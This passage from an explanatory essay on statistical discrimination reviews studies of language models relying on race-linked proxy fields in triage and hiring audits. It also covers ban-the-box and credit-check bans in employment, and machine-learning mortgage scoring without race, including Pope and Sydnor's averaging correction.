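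The eighty examples could have misled the models, because the useless proxies happened to correlate slightly with the risk scores. But when Wu and Xiao removed that correlation, Sonnet's reliance was still 22 points. When they raised the correlation to 0.4, Sonnet's reliance increased by 12 points and the regression's by only 2. The regression accounted for the fact that most of what the proxies seemed to predict was already in the other fields, but Sonnet apparently did not.

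Every useless field in the audit was also linked to the group, so the audit does not show whether the models overuse group-linked fields in particular or any useless number they are given. Patients in the lower group would be at a disadvantage either way.

### Why 24 points and 21 points mean different things

Many audits change a group-linked detail and record whether the decision changes. Such an audit would give almost the same result for DeepSeek in the top and bottom rows, since its reliance was 24 points in one and 21 in the other.

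In the top row, the proxies have no effect on who is sicker, so whenever the replacement changes DeepSeek's choice, one of its two answers must be wrong. The warranted reliance is 0, so all 24 points of DeepSeek's reliance are excess.

In the bottom row, the replacement changes the target's true risk, and the choice under the true rule changes in 27 of the 99 pairs. A model that never changed its answer would pass the usual kind of audit, but it would be wrong about each of those 27 patients in one of the two versions. DeepSeek's reliance is 21 points, which is 2 below the regression's and 6 below the true rule's. Wu and Xiao judge it against the regression and call it close to appropriate.

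So a changed decision isn't evidence of irrational use unless we know how much the changed field predicts. A match with the benchmark also doesn't show that the model understood the evidence. DeepSeek's reliance barely changed between the two rows, and it ended up close to the benchmark because the benchmark shifted. In the bottom row, DeepSeek still misranked 29% of the pairs, compared with 4% for the regression.

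(DeepSeek's figures also need some caution because it often changed its answer when the two patients swapped places in the prompt. Among pairs where the order made no difference, its reliance in the top row was only about 3 points. Wu and Xiao reply that leaving out the other pairs may remove the very cases in which the proxies matter.)

Accuracy can't replace the benchmark either. Suppose a model always picks the sicker patient when she has the higher group's values, but only 80% of the time when she has the lower group's. If the two cases are equally common, the model is 90% accurate, yet its reliance on fields that predict nothing is 20 points. In one of Wu and Xiao's tests with useless proxies, Sonnet and DeepSeek misranked almost the same share of pairs, 31% and 30%, but Sonnet's reliance was −1 point and DeepSeek's was 16.

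Accuracy can improve while the model's behaviour stays the same. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points from the top row to the bottom. Wu and Xiao scored its top-row choices against the bottom row's true ranking, which accounted for 12 of the 15 points. Qwen was already relying on the proxies in the top row, so many of its mistakes became correct answers when the proxies affected the true ranking.

### Ordered labels and field names

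The model may rely on a useless field because it treats a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands. They labeled the bands either as level 1 to level 4 or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which carry the same information but have no obvious order.

| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
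| Sonnet | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered levels increased reliance in Sonnet, GPT and Qwen, and probably in DeepSeek, although its interval includes zero. Order can't fully explain the reliance, because Qwen's reliance on the arbitrary codes was still 10 points. Many real fields, such as income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores, are ordered and also differ between racial groups. A model that relies more on ordered fields could therefore disadvantage a racial group even if it has learned no association with that group.

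How much a model relies on a field also depends on the field's name. Wu and Xiao gave the same proxy values either neutral medical names, such as "inflammation composite", or social names, such as "community health index". In prompts without examples, social names reduced reliance on useless proxies by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. This may be partly because a high community health index sounds good, although the prompt said that higher values meant greater severity. The models may also have learned in training to be careful with fields that suggest a social group.

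That caution can also lead a model to ignore proxies that do predict risk. In another test without examples, the true rule's reliance on such proxies was 10 points. Given the same numbers, Sonnet relied on them too much with neutral names (17 points) and too little with social names (about zero). Adding eighty examples removed much of the effect of the names, but all four models' reliance on useless proxies was then between 17 and 26 points even with social names.

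### Hospital records and the payer field

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of real diabetes patients from American hospitals. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. A rule fitted to actual readmissions within thirty days used nine clinical fields to determine which patient was at higher risk. The proxies for race were the patient's payer (usually an insurer) and the source of admission, which the rule did not use. The prompt never gave the patient's race. Wu and Xiao used race only to replace these two fields with values typical of similar patients of the other race, Black or white.

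Across 1,200 pairs, the replacement changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.9). This fits the explanation about ordered labels, because payers have no natural order. But the replacement altered the target's record in only 379 pairs, and it seldom moved anyone between Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and private insurance.

Wu and Xiao then switched every target from the private insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, and changed the rule so that being on Medicaid raised a patient's risk. The true rule's reliance on the payer field was then 10.4 points and Sonnet's was 40.3, an excess of about 30. Sonnet evidently responds to the payer field far more strongly than the rule warrants, so the near-zero result doesn't show that Sonnet ignores who pays for a patient's care.

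### Decisions when only the name changes

Other researchers have found much smaller effects when they changed people's names. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models about job applicants, loans and medical triage. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They ran 34 tests on different combinations of model, type of decision and instructions, and found a group effect in only four after correcting for the number of tests.

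All four were in hiring. The average scores of the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest each time. In two other tests, scores for the same profile varied widely between names, but no group consistently scored highest. An early draft wrongly described random variation of this kind as substantial disparity, because it compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two. Even when scores are random, the first gap is on average about 2.25 times the second.

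Although the benchmark is for agents, no model uses a tool, and each decision is a single response, even when the instructions ask the model to imagine a panel of reviewers. The hiring tests would detect a large effect 98% of the time but a moderate one only 66%. The triage results are weaker still, partly because the yes-or-no question implied that triage turns patients away, when, as a clinician pointed out, it sets priorities.

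These results are compatible with Wu and Xiao's. Unlike an income band, a name has no numerical order for a model to misread, and developers may have trained models not to react to names that suggest race. A model could therefore pass every test of this kind and still give too much weight to an income band.

An average effect near zero can also hide differences in how a model judges each group. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, rate 10,800 invented software developers against 16 project descriptions on a 10-point scale. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name changed the score by 0.002 on average and an Arabic man's name by 0.001. But the model weighed other qualities differently depending on the name. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic name lowered the score by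 0.026 points. Having too little experience lowered the scores of Arabic-named men by 0.071 less than those of European-named men, leaving them 0.045 ahead. Having no reputation on the platform lowered their scores by 0.068 more, leaving them 0.094 behind.

Phelps's formula also gives the same signal different weights in different groups, so unequal weights could be rational if experience or reputation predicts performance better for some groups. Hoffmann and colleagues had no performance data, so they couldn't check this. Their claim that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" seems too strong for differences this small, given that too little experience alone lowered scores by 2.25 points. Their follow-up tests are more concerning. Names had more influence when the model ranked candidates against each other, and in a second occupation, writing content for search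 engines, women scored lower on average.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, found larger effects when profiles stated these attributes explicitly. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Post-training is the stage that teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences. After it, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The effects were much smaller before post-training.

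The models also gave all three groups more credit for general skills but penalized them more when work experience was missing. Employers who infer ability from group membership might do the same. Wang and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the models' inferences are accurate, so the results could reflect rational inference or harmful bias.

### What prompting leaves open about training on a reward

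None of the models in these experiments were rewarded for correct answers. Wu and Xiao supplied their eighty examples in a prompt, which left the models' weights unchanged. A hospital could instead train a system on thousands of past cases and correct it after each error. The theory predicts that such a system would learn to ignore useless proxies and use predictive ones, as the regression did. The prompted models' failure to do this is therefore not evidence that the incentive is weak. Better training might even make a system respond more to group-linked fields, if those fields are informative and it had been underusing them.

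A simulation also leaves out the hardest part of judging a real system, finding out how much reliance on fields linked to race is warranted. Wu and Xiao knew the answer because they wrote the rule. A hospital would have to estimate it from records, and if those records understate how ill one group's patients were, a system could match the estimate perfectly and still be wrong about those patients.

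Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, first fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that didn't refer to people. They then trained it to get high scores from a reward model, a second program that predicts which responses people prefer. The prompts for this second stage came in pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender, in cases where this shouldn't affect the answer.

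Training made the model more helpful, but also made its answers depend more on the group named in the prompt. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored even identical responses differently depending on the group. Demir and colleagues took the model's responses for one group, changed the words that referred to the group, and scored them under a second group's prompt. Before training, the altered responses scored about the same as responses written for the second group, but after training they scored lower. The model had therefore learned to write what the reward model preferred for each group. Four modified training methods slowed this change, but none prevented it.

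This case is closer to the biased human reviewers in Ashurst and colleagues' example than to the hospital. The reward was a prediction of people's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight a language model would learn to give group-linked fields if its reward depended on whether patients were readmitted or borrowers repaid their loans.

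## Employers who may not ask about criminal records

Employers gain from good hires, whereas the language models in those experiments had nothing to gain from correct answers. American "ban the box" laws provide a test of what employers do when they lose a piece of information about each applicant. The box is the question on a job application about criminal convictions, usually answered by ticking yes or no. The laws delay the question but still allow a background check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy, although many versions cover only government jobs.

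Supporters of these laws hope that an employer who has met an applicant will find it harder to reject him over an old conviction. Many also expect the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. But the laws do the opposite of a group-blind rule, because they hide a fact about the individual and leave his race visible, or at least easy to guess from his name.

### What Phelps's formula predicts

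In Phelps's formula, a noisier score gets a lower weight, w. For two applicants with the same score from different groups:

gap in estimates = (1 − w) × difference between group means

In Case 1, two applicants who score 60 get estimates of 55 and 50. Suppose the score sums up everything on the application, including the criminal record. If removing the record raises the noise variance from 100 to 300, w falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the estimates become 52.5 and 45, and the gap between them grows from 5 points to 7.5. With no individual information, the gap would be 10 points, the difference between the group means.

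As in Case 2, extra noise hurts high scorers and helps low scorers, so the effect on hiring depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 50, it hires half of the first group with or without the record, but losing the record cuts the share it hires from the second group from about 8% to 2%. With a cutoff of 35, losing the record would raise that share from 76% to 84%.

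### Fifteen thousand job applications

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the prediction by sending about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious men aged 21 or 22. The applications were for entry-level jobs, mostly at restaurant and retail chains in New Jersey and New York City. Each employer received a pair of applications, one from a Black man and one from a white man, and Agan and Starr randomly assigned felony convictions to the applicants. They sent some applications before the laws took effect in 2015 and some afterwards.

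Some employers had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not change their application forms. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in the racial gap at these employers from the change at those that had to remove the box. This helps rule out other causes, such as a general shift in the job market.

Employers that asked about convictions called back 13.4% of applicants without a conviction and 8.2% of applicants with one. Before the laws banned the question, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards they got 43% more. The gap grew by about 4 percentage points, which is large given that the overall callback rate was just under 12%.

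Agan and Starr also found that after the box was removed, Black applicants without records lost callbacks and white applicants with records gained them. There was no similar loss for white applicants without records or gain for Black applicants with records. Dislike of Black applicants alone would not explain this change, since it should have been just as strong when the box was there. Employers seem to have used race to guess whether applicants had records. Two other possible clues, a year out of work and a high-school equivalency certificate in place of a diploma, did not significantly affect callbacks.

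### How accurate the employers' guesses were

Agan and Starr think that employers were relying on "exaggerated impressions" of racial differences in conviction rates. They cite estimates that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. A rough calculation with their callback rates supports them. Suppose that an employer who can't see records calls back each group at the average of the two rates, weighted by how many of its members the employer thinks have a record:

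callback rate = 13.4 − 5.2 × believed share with a record

If employers had accurate beliefs, the rate would be 12.1% for Black applicants and 13.1% for white ones, a gap of 1 percentage point. A gap of 4 points would require the two groups' conviction rates to differ by 77 percentage points. Conviction rates among young men looking for this kind of work may be higher than in the general population, but the two groups' rates can't plausibly differ by that much.

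The same calculation shows who pays for an exaggerated belief. These are the changes in callback rates, in percentage points, for a group in which 25% have a record:

| Employer believes | No record | Record | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% have a record | −1.3 | +3.9 | 0 |
| 60% have a record | −3.1 | +2.1 | −1.8 |

If employers who can't ask about criminal records accurately estimate how common records are in a group, members without records lose callbacks to members with them, but the group as a whole loses none. If employers overestimate how common records are, the group also gets fewer callbacks overall.

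The calculation assumes that callbacks fall in proportion to the chance of a record. An employer with only a few interviews to offer might rank its applicants and call the top ones. Then even a small difference between groups, accurately estimated, could produce a large gap in callbacks, as the hiring cutoff did with the maths and statistics degrees. So the callback rates make exaggerated beliefs likely but don't prove them. Agan and Starr, unlike Bohren and colleagues, did not ask employers what they believed.

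### From callbacks to jobs

Studies that use fictitious applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) measured actual employment from 2004 to 2014 with data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. It compared how employment changed for men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree in places that adopted a ban-the-box law and in places that had not. After a law took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, although the second estimate was only marginally significant. White men's employment did not change overall.

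Several details fit statistical discrimination. The effect on Black men was smaller in the South, where an employer that avoided young Black men would have fewer applicants left. It was larger when national unemployment was high and employers could be choosy, as Phelps's formula would predict. Employment of Black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees rose by 2.8 points. Doleac and Hansen suggest that employers turned to older applicants because they worry most about recent time in prison. Employers who simply disliked hiring Black men would have had no reason to make that switch.

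Later work by Kaestner and Wang weakened the main result. They reproduced the fall in young Black men's employment up to 2014 but found a statistically insignificant rise of about 2 points from 2014 to 2019. They also traced the earlier fall to laws covering only state government jobs, which appeared to cut employment by about 10 points even though only about 2% of the men in the sample had such jobs. In areas with many state workers, where the effect should have been strongest, it was close to zero. Kaestner and Wang conclude that the original finding was probably spurious. However, their own estimate for the whole period is a fall of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 4.6 to a rise of 0.5, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as Doleac and Hansen's.

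Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and reran the analysis. The estimates from the Current Population Survey hardly changed. But the American Community Survey, with its much larger sample, now showed no effect on employment, and the difference between the two surveys was statistically significant. Doleac and Hansen had found weaker effects in the American Community Survey and attributed this partly to a 2008 change in its employment questions. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the makeup of the samples or the survey weights caused the disagreement, and only limited evidence that the surveys' different frequencies did. Because the larger survey should detect an effect of the size found in the smaller one, its null result deserves more weight than a null result usually does.

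None of this work re-examined the callback result, so it still stands, but the fall in employment is now in doubt. The two are compatible because Agan and Starr studied private employers that had to change their forms. According to Kaestner and Wang, laws covering private employers applied to only 3% of young men without degrees in 2013 and 9% in 2014, so Doleac and Hansen's data include few people covered by such laws. Compliance is also patchy. In 2016, 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St. Paul were still asking about criminal records.

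### People with records

The laws are meant to help people with convictions, but a law could do that while hurting others in their group. *Ban the Box?* (2022) notes that the net effect depends on how much people with records gain, how much people without them lose, and how many there are of each. If a quarter of a group has a record, the group benefits overall only if people with records gain, on average, more than three times what the others lose.

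It is not clear that people with criminal records gain much from ban-the-box laws. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that the laws raised the probability that someone with a conviction had a government job by about 30%. But Kaestner and Wang's review also includes a study by Rose, who found no effect on employment in Seattle, and one by Jackson and Zhao, who found that employment among people with records in Massachusetts fell by two to three percentage points. Kaestner and Wang doubt the Massachusetts estimate because employment trends there differed before the law.

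A gain at the first stage of hiring can also disappear at the next. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, examined almost 23,000 applications to a Texas medical centre that reached the background check. The centre voluntarily removed the criminal-record box from its application form in 2014, but people with records became no more likely to get a conditional offer. They suggest that managers may have started to rely more on personal traits that correlate with having a record. The study covered one employer, had no comparison group, and did not include data on race.

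### Bans on credit checks

Some American employers check applicants' credit reports. Several states have restricted the practice, partly because Black applicants have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Among newly hired Black workers, the rate of dismissals and other involuntary departures rose by 4 percentage points, as one would expect if employers made worse matches with less information.

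In Bartik and Nelson's theory, the harm depends on how precise the banned signal is compared with the remaining ones, and not necessarily on which group has the better average. Their estimates suggest that interviews are noisier signals for Black applicants, so credit reports were especially useful to them. Phelps's formula shows why this matters even when two groups are equally good. Let both have a mean of 50 and a skill variance of 100, and let an employer hire anyone with an estimate of at least 60:

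| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise variance of credit report | 200 | 200 |
| Noise variance of interview | 200 | 600 |
| Hired using both | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Hired using interview only | 4.2% | 0.4% |

When two signals have independent errors with variances a and b, the combined noise variance is 1 / (1/a + 1/b), which gives 100 for the first group and 150 for the second. The credit report is equally accurate for everyone, but without it the first group loses about half of its hires and the second loses nearly all of them.

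Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* (2016) found that bans on employer credit checks increased employment in the areas with the lowest credit scores. But employers began to ask for more education and experience, and Black workers ended up relatively worse off. As with criminal records, a ban can help people who have the unfavourable mark while hurting the racial group that more often has it, because the two groups only partly overlap.

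Clifford and Shoag cite earlier work suggesting that a low credit score doesn't predict poor performance at work. If so, the bans on credit checks removed information that only seemed useful. But the rise in involuntary departures suggests that the information was useful, because losing a worthless signal should not have made matches between workers and jobs worse.

### Deleting an input from a program

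A hiring program trained to predict good employees has the same incentive as these employers. If its designer deletes the conviction field and retrains it, anything in the remaining data that correlates with convictions becomes more useful, including race or a proxy for it. Hiding the high school from the grade predictor had a similar effect, making race useful when it had been useless before. The designer therefore has to measure the program's reliance on group membership again after retraining, because the old measurement can't reveal weights the program learned later. Deleting an input that predicts nothing, like the useless proxies in Wu and Xiao's top row, has no such effect on an optimal program.

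Adding an accurate signal about individuals can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen cite Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let people who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race. In another study they cite, Autor and Scarborough found that a retail chain's personality test left the racial mix of its staff unchanged, even though minority applicants scored lower on it. Managers had apparently already assumed that minority applicants would score about that low.

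This does not mean that employers should have the conviction data. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for the bans, objects in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* that researchers blame the policy for racism that it merely exposes. Federal law forbids employers to reject Black applicants because of a generalization about criminal records, even an accurate one, but that law is hard to enforce. Agan and Starr suggest either stronger enforcement or a change in employers' incentives, such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records. If the credit were large enough that employers lost nothing by hiring someone with a record, they would have no reason to guess who has one.

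## Mortgage lending by machine learning without the borrower's race

Unlike ban-the-box laws, which hide a fact about each applicant and leave race visible, American credit law forbids lenders to consider race but lets them use a detailed record of each applicant's debts and payments. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a median credit score of 743 for white people, 671 for Hispanic people and 604 for Black people, with gaps that appear before the age of 30. Because credit records differ this much between groups, a program that learns to predict default from them can recover part of the effect of race without having race as an input.

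### How a credit marker takes on part of the effect of race

Suppose that a borrower's chance of default, in percentage points, is:

default risk = 10 − 2z + 4B

Here z is 1 for borrowers with a good marker in their credit file, such as a long history of paying on time, and 0 for everyone else. B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The 4 points could come from differences in savings or job security that credit files don't record, rather than from race itself. Half of all borrowers have the marker. Group B makes up 60% of the borrowers without it and 20% of those with it.

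A lender that knows both facts can predict each borrower's risk exactly. A group-blind lender does best by predicting the average risk of borrowers with the same marker:

without the marker: 10 + 4 × 0.6 = 12.4

with the marker: 8 + 4 × 0.2 = 8.8

The marker now lowers predicted risk by 3.6 points instead of 2. The extra 1.6 points come from multiplying the effect of being in group B (4 points) by the difference in group B's share between people without the marker and people with it (0.6 − 0.2). Like the hiring program that penalized statistics degrees, this one penalizes a missing marker partly because people without it are more often in group B.

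*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts default from postcodes and may end up refusing mostly people of one ethnic origin.

Leaving out race still narrows the gap in this example. With race as an input, the average prediction is 13.5 for group B and 8.7 for group A. Without it, the averages are 11.5 and 10. (Supplying gender closed a gap in Ashurst and colleagues' music test, but men and women in that test really did perform equally well.) However, a lender that doesn't see race gives the marker almost twice the weight it should.

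### Pope and Sydnor's correction

Deleting the marker would remove the inflated weight, but also the 2 points of real information. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep the information. The lender first estimates the model with the protected attribute included, which gives each input its proper weight. It then scores everyone as if they had the average value of the attribute. Group B makes up 40% of all borrowers, so the formula becomes:

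corrected risk = 10 − 2z + 4 × 0.4 = 11.6 − 2z

The prediction is 11.6 without the marker and 9.6 with it. Unlike the grade predictor corrected for race, this predictor uses race only to find the weights, so it gives the same prediction to any two people with the same file.

| Inputs | Without marker | With marker | Extra squared error | Gap between group averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
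| Marker and race | A: 10; B: 14 | A: 8; B: 12 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Marker only | 12.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Marker, corrected | 11.6 | 9.6 | 3.84 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 10.6 | 10.6 | 6.44 | 0 |

Dropping race adds 3.2 to the squared error because borrowers with the same marker differ in risk by 4 points depending on their group. The correction moves every prediction by another 0.8, adding 0.8² = 0.64. Deleting the marker would instead add 3.24. Pope and Sydnor likewise say that their method predicts better than restricting contentious inputs outright. They illustrated the method with data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers.

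The remaining gap of 0.8 exists because two thirds of group A have the marker but only a quarter of group B do. The correction treats this difference as legitimate, but someone who thinks past discrimination kept group B from getting the marker would disagree.

Insurance researchers have proposed the same averaging, partly because European law bans insurers from pricing by gender. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) credits it to Lindholm and co-authors, who in 2022 called the result a "discrimination-free price". Their version works with any prediction model, not just a weighted sum. For a person with the file x:

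blind price = sum over groups of [risk for x in that group × group's share among people with x]

discrimination-free price = sum over groups of [risk for x in that group × a fixed share]

The two prices differ only in the shares they use. The blind price uses shares that change with x, which amounts to inferring the protected attribute from the file, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out. If the attribute predicts nothing once x is known, the prices are identical.

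The fixed share is usually the group's share of the population, but an insurer may choose another. In the mortgage example, a share of one half would give predictions of 12 and 10. Their average of 11 is higher than the true average risk of 10.6, so prices based on them would overcharge borrowers as a whole. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) calls a similar rule "mistaken identity" because it makes a decision-maker act as if everyone belonged to one blended group.

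The method requires a risk estimate for each kind of file in each group. This is easy to get with a single marker, but with hundreds of inputs, some combinations will occur almost entirely in one group, so the risk estimate for the other group will be a guess.

### Who pays for the lost accuracy

Squared error doesn't show who bears the cost. Suppose that the lender breaks even on a loan with a 12% risk of default, gains $100 for every point below that and loses $100 for every point above it. It approves everyone whose predicted risk is 12% or less. For every 100 applicants, of whom 60 are in group A and 40 in group B, the results are:

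| Inputs | Approved from A | Approved from B | Defaults | Lender's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker and race | 60 | 10 | 6.4 | $20,000 |
| Marker only | 40 | 10 | 4.4 | $16,000 |
| Marker, corrected | 60 | 40 | 10.6 | $14,000 |

When the lender drops race, it loses $4,000 and nobody in group B gains anything. Twenty applicants from group A who don't have the marker no longer get loans, even though their risk is only 10%, because the lender can't distinguish them from members of group B whose risk is 14%.

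With the correction, the lender approves those 20 applicants again, along with 30 from group B. This costs the lender a further $2,000, because it earns $4,000 on the newly approved members of group A and loses $6,000 on those of group B. About 26 of the 30 will repay, and they benefit most. The more generous prediction may harm the other four, who will default and may lose their homes and savings and end up with a worse credit record than if the lender had refused them.

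The results depend on the cutoff. If the lender broke even at 11%, the blind and corrected programs would both approve exactly the people with the marker.

If a lender approves everyone and sets interest rates by predicted risk, the correction raises the predicted risk of borrowers with the marker by 0.8 points and lowers everyone else's by the same amount, so borrowers with the marker pay more and the others pay less. Most of those who pay more are in group A, but members of group B who have the marker also pay more. The lender loses little unless borrowers with the marker leave for a competitor that doesn't correct its weights.

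### What more flexible models add

Mortgage lenders have many markers, and machine learning can find patterns in them that a simple formula misses. This can widen the gap between groups in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In a hypothetical population with three equally large income bands, group B makes up 20% of the low band, 60% of the middle band and 20% of the high band. Average default risk in the three bands is 10.8, 12.4 and 10.8. A straight line fitted to these averages is flat, so a simple model predicts 11.3 for everyone. A flexible model predicts the higher risk in the middle band, which raises predictions for 60% of group B but only 20% of group A.

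The hump may exist because people with middle incomes are riskier whatever their group. In that case, the flexible model has found a real relationship between income and default that happens to hurt group B. Alternatively, income may be irrelevant and the risk may be 10 + 4B. The flexible model is then using income to estimate who is likely to be in group B, which researchers call triangulation.

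Giving both models the borrower's race separates the two explanations. The flexible model keeps most of its advantage if risk depends only on income, but loses all of it if risk depends only on race, because the simple model then becomes perfect.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Predictably Unequal?*, using data on almost ten million American mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall seriously behind on their payments within three years. Their traditional model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Their main machine-learning model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

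The random forest predicted default more accurately. It lowered the predicted risk of many borrowers and raised that of others, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to have theirs lowered. Fuster and colleagues then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. With the random forest, slightly more people got loans, but interest rates varied more both between groups and within them.

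Most of this came from flexibility and only a small part from triangulation. Adding race as an input also improved the accuracy of either kind of model very little. The result limits what a correction for proxies can achieve in this market. If the relationship between income and default really is curved, Pope and Sydnor's method will keep that curve, and the group whose incomes predict more default will still pay more.

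The finding applies to people who got mortgages, because lenders have no repayment records for people they turned away. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* found substantially larger racial gaps in credit scores in the general population than earlier work found in mortgage data. The effects on everyone who might want a mortgage could therefore be different.

### Noisier credit files for minority borrowers

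A lender can also weight every input correctly and still know less about one group than another. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups. They combined the credit records of 50 million Americans with property deeds, data on lenders, and marketing data that indicated each person's race and income.

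They also checked whether rejected applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans, because a refused mortgage leaves no repayment record. Among people who did get mortgages, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage.

The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Accuracy here means the area under the curve, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

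Credit scores' lower accuracy for minority borrowers has two possible causes, which need different remedies. The scoring model might fit these borrowers badly, perhaps because the law keeps race out of it, or their credit files might contain less information. Blattner and Nelson tested the first explanation by training a separate model for each group, and by giving minority borrowers more influence in training. Neither made much difference, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of inputs. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap in accuracy.

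This agrees with Fuster and colleagues' finding that race adds little accuracy. The two results suggest that American lenders lose little accuracy by obeying the ban on using race, far less than one might expect from the 3.2 in the invented example.

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how much lenders learn from credit scores and how much from other information. They used the periodic examinations in which American regulators check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before these examinations, so the additional borrowers are those the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If they default much more often than the average borrower, the bank's screening must be informative.

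From this they estimated that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, so its variance is almost five times as large. If true quality had a variance of 100 in both groups, and the noise had a variance of 100 for the majority, Phelps's formula would give the score a weight of 0.5 for majority applicants and 0.17 for minority applicants. The lender can give the score less weight without knowing an applicant's race, because it can see that the credit file is thin.

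In Blattner and Nelson's model, making scores equally precise for both groups would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were already worth lending to. Noise therefore hurts both creditworthy minority applicants, who don't get loans, and lenders, who miss out on profitable ones. The model holds interest rates fixed and assumes that quality and noise follow bell curves, so the size of the effect is less certain than the difference in accuracy.

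Reweighting the inputs can't supply information missing from the file. Lenders would need new data, such as records of rent payments. The problem also tends to perpetuate itself, since people who can't get a loan don't build the history that would help them get the next one.

### US law on race and neutral rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in the 1970s, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes, so a lender can't add race to a credit score just because it predicts default. Programmers usually respond by leaving race out of the data, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that it is far from obvious what else they would have to leave out. The marker in the invented example is both a proxy for race and a real predictor of default, and a rule that bans proxies gives no guidance about such an input.

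*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes a practical test. If a model predicts equally well with and without an input linked to a protected attribute, the firm has no business reason to include that input, and among equally accurate models the firm should choose the one that relies least on proxies. Firms would lose nothing by following this test, provided that future applicants resemble past ones. But the test wouldn't require Pope and Sydnor's correction, because the correction makes predictions slightly worse.

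Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" for almost fifty years, starting in 1977. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification, even if the lender never considered race. This disparate-impact liability gave lenders a reason to check whether their models put too much weight on proxies for race.

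In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the regulation's effects test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped applying the test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August.

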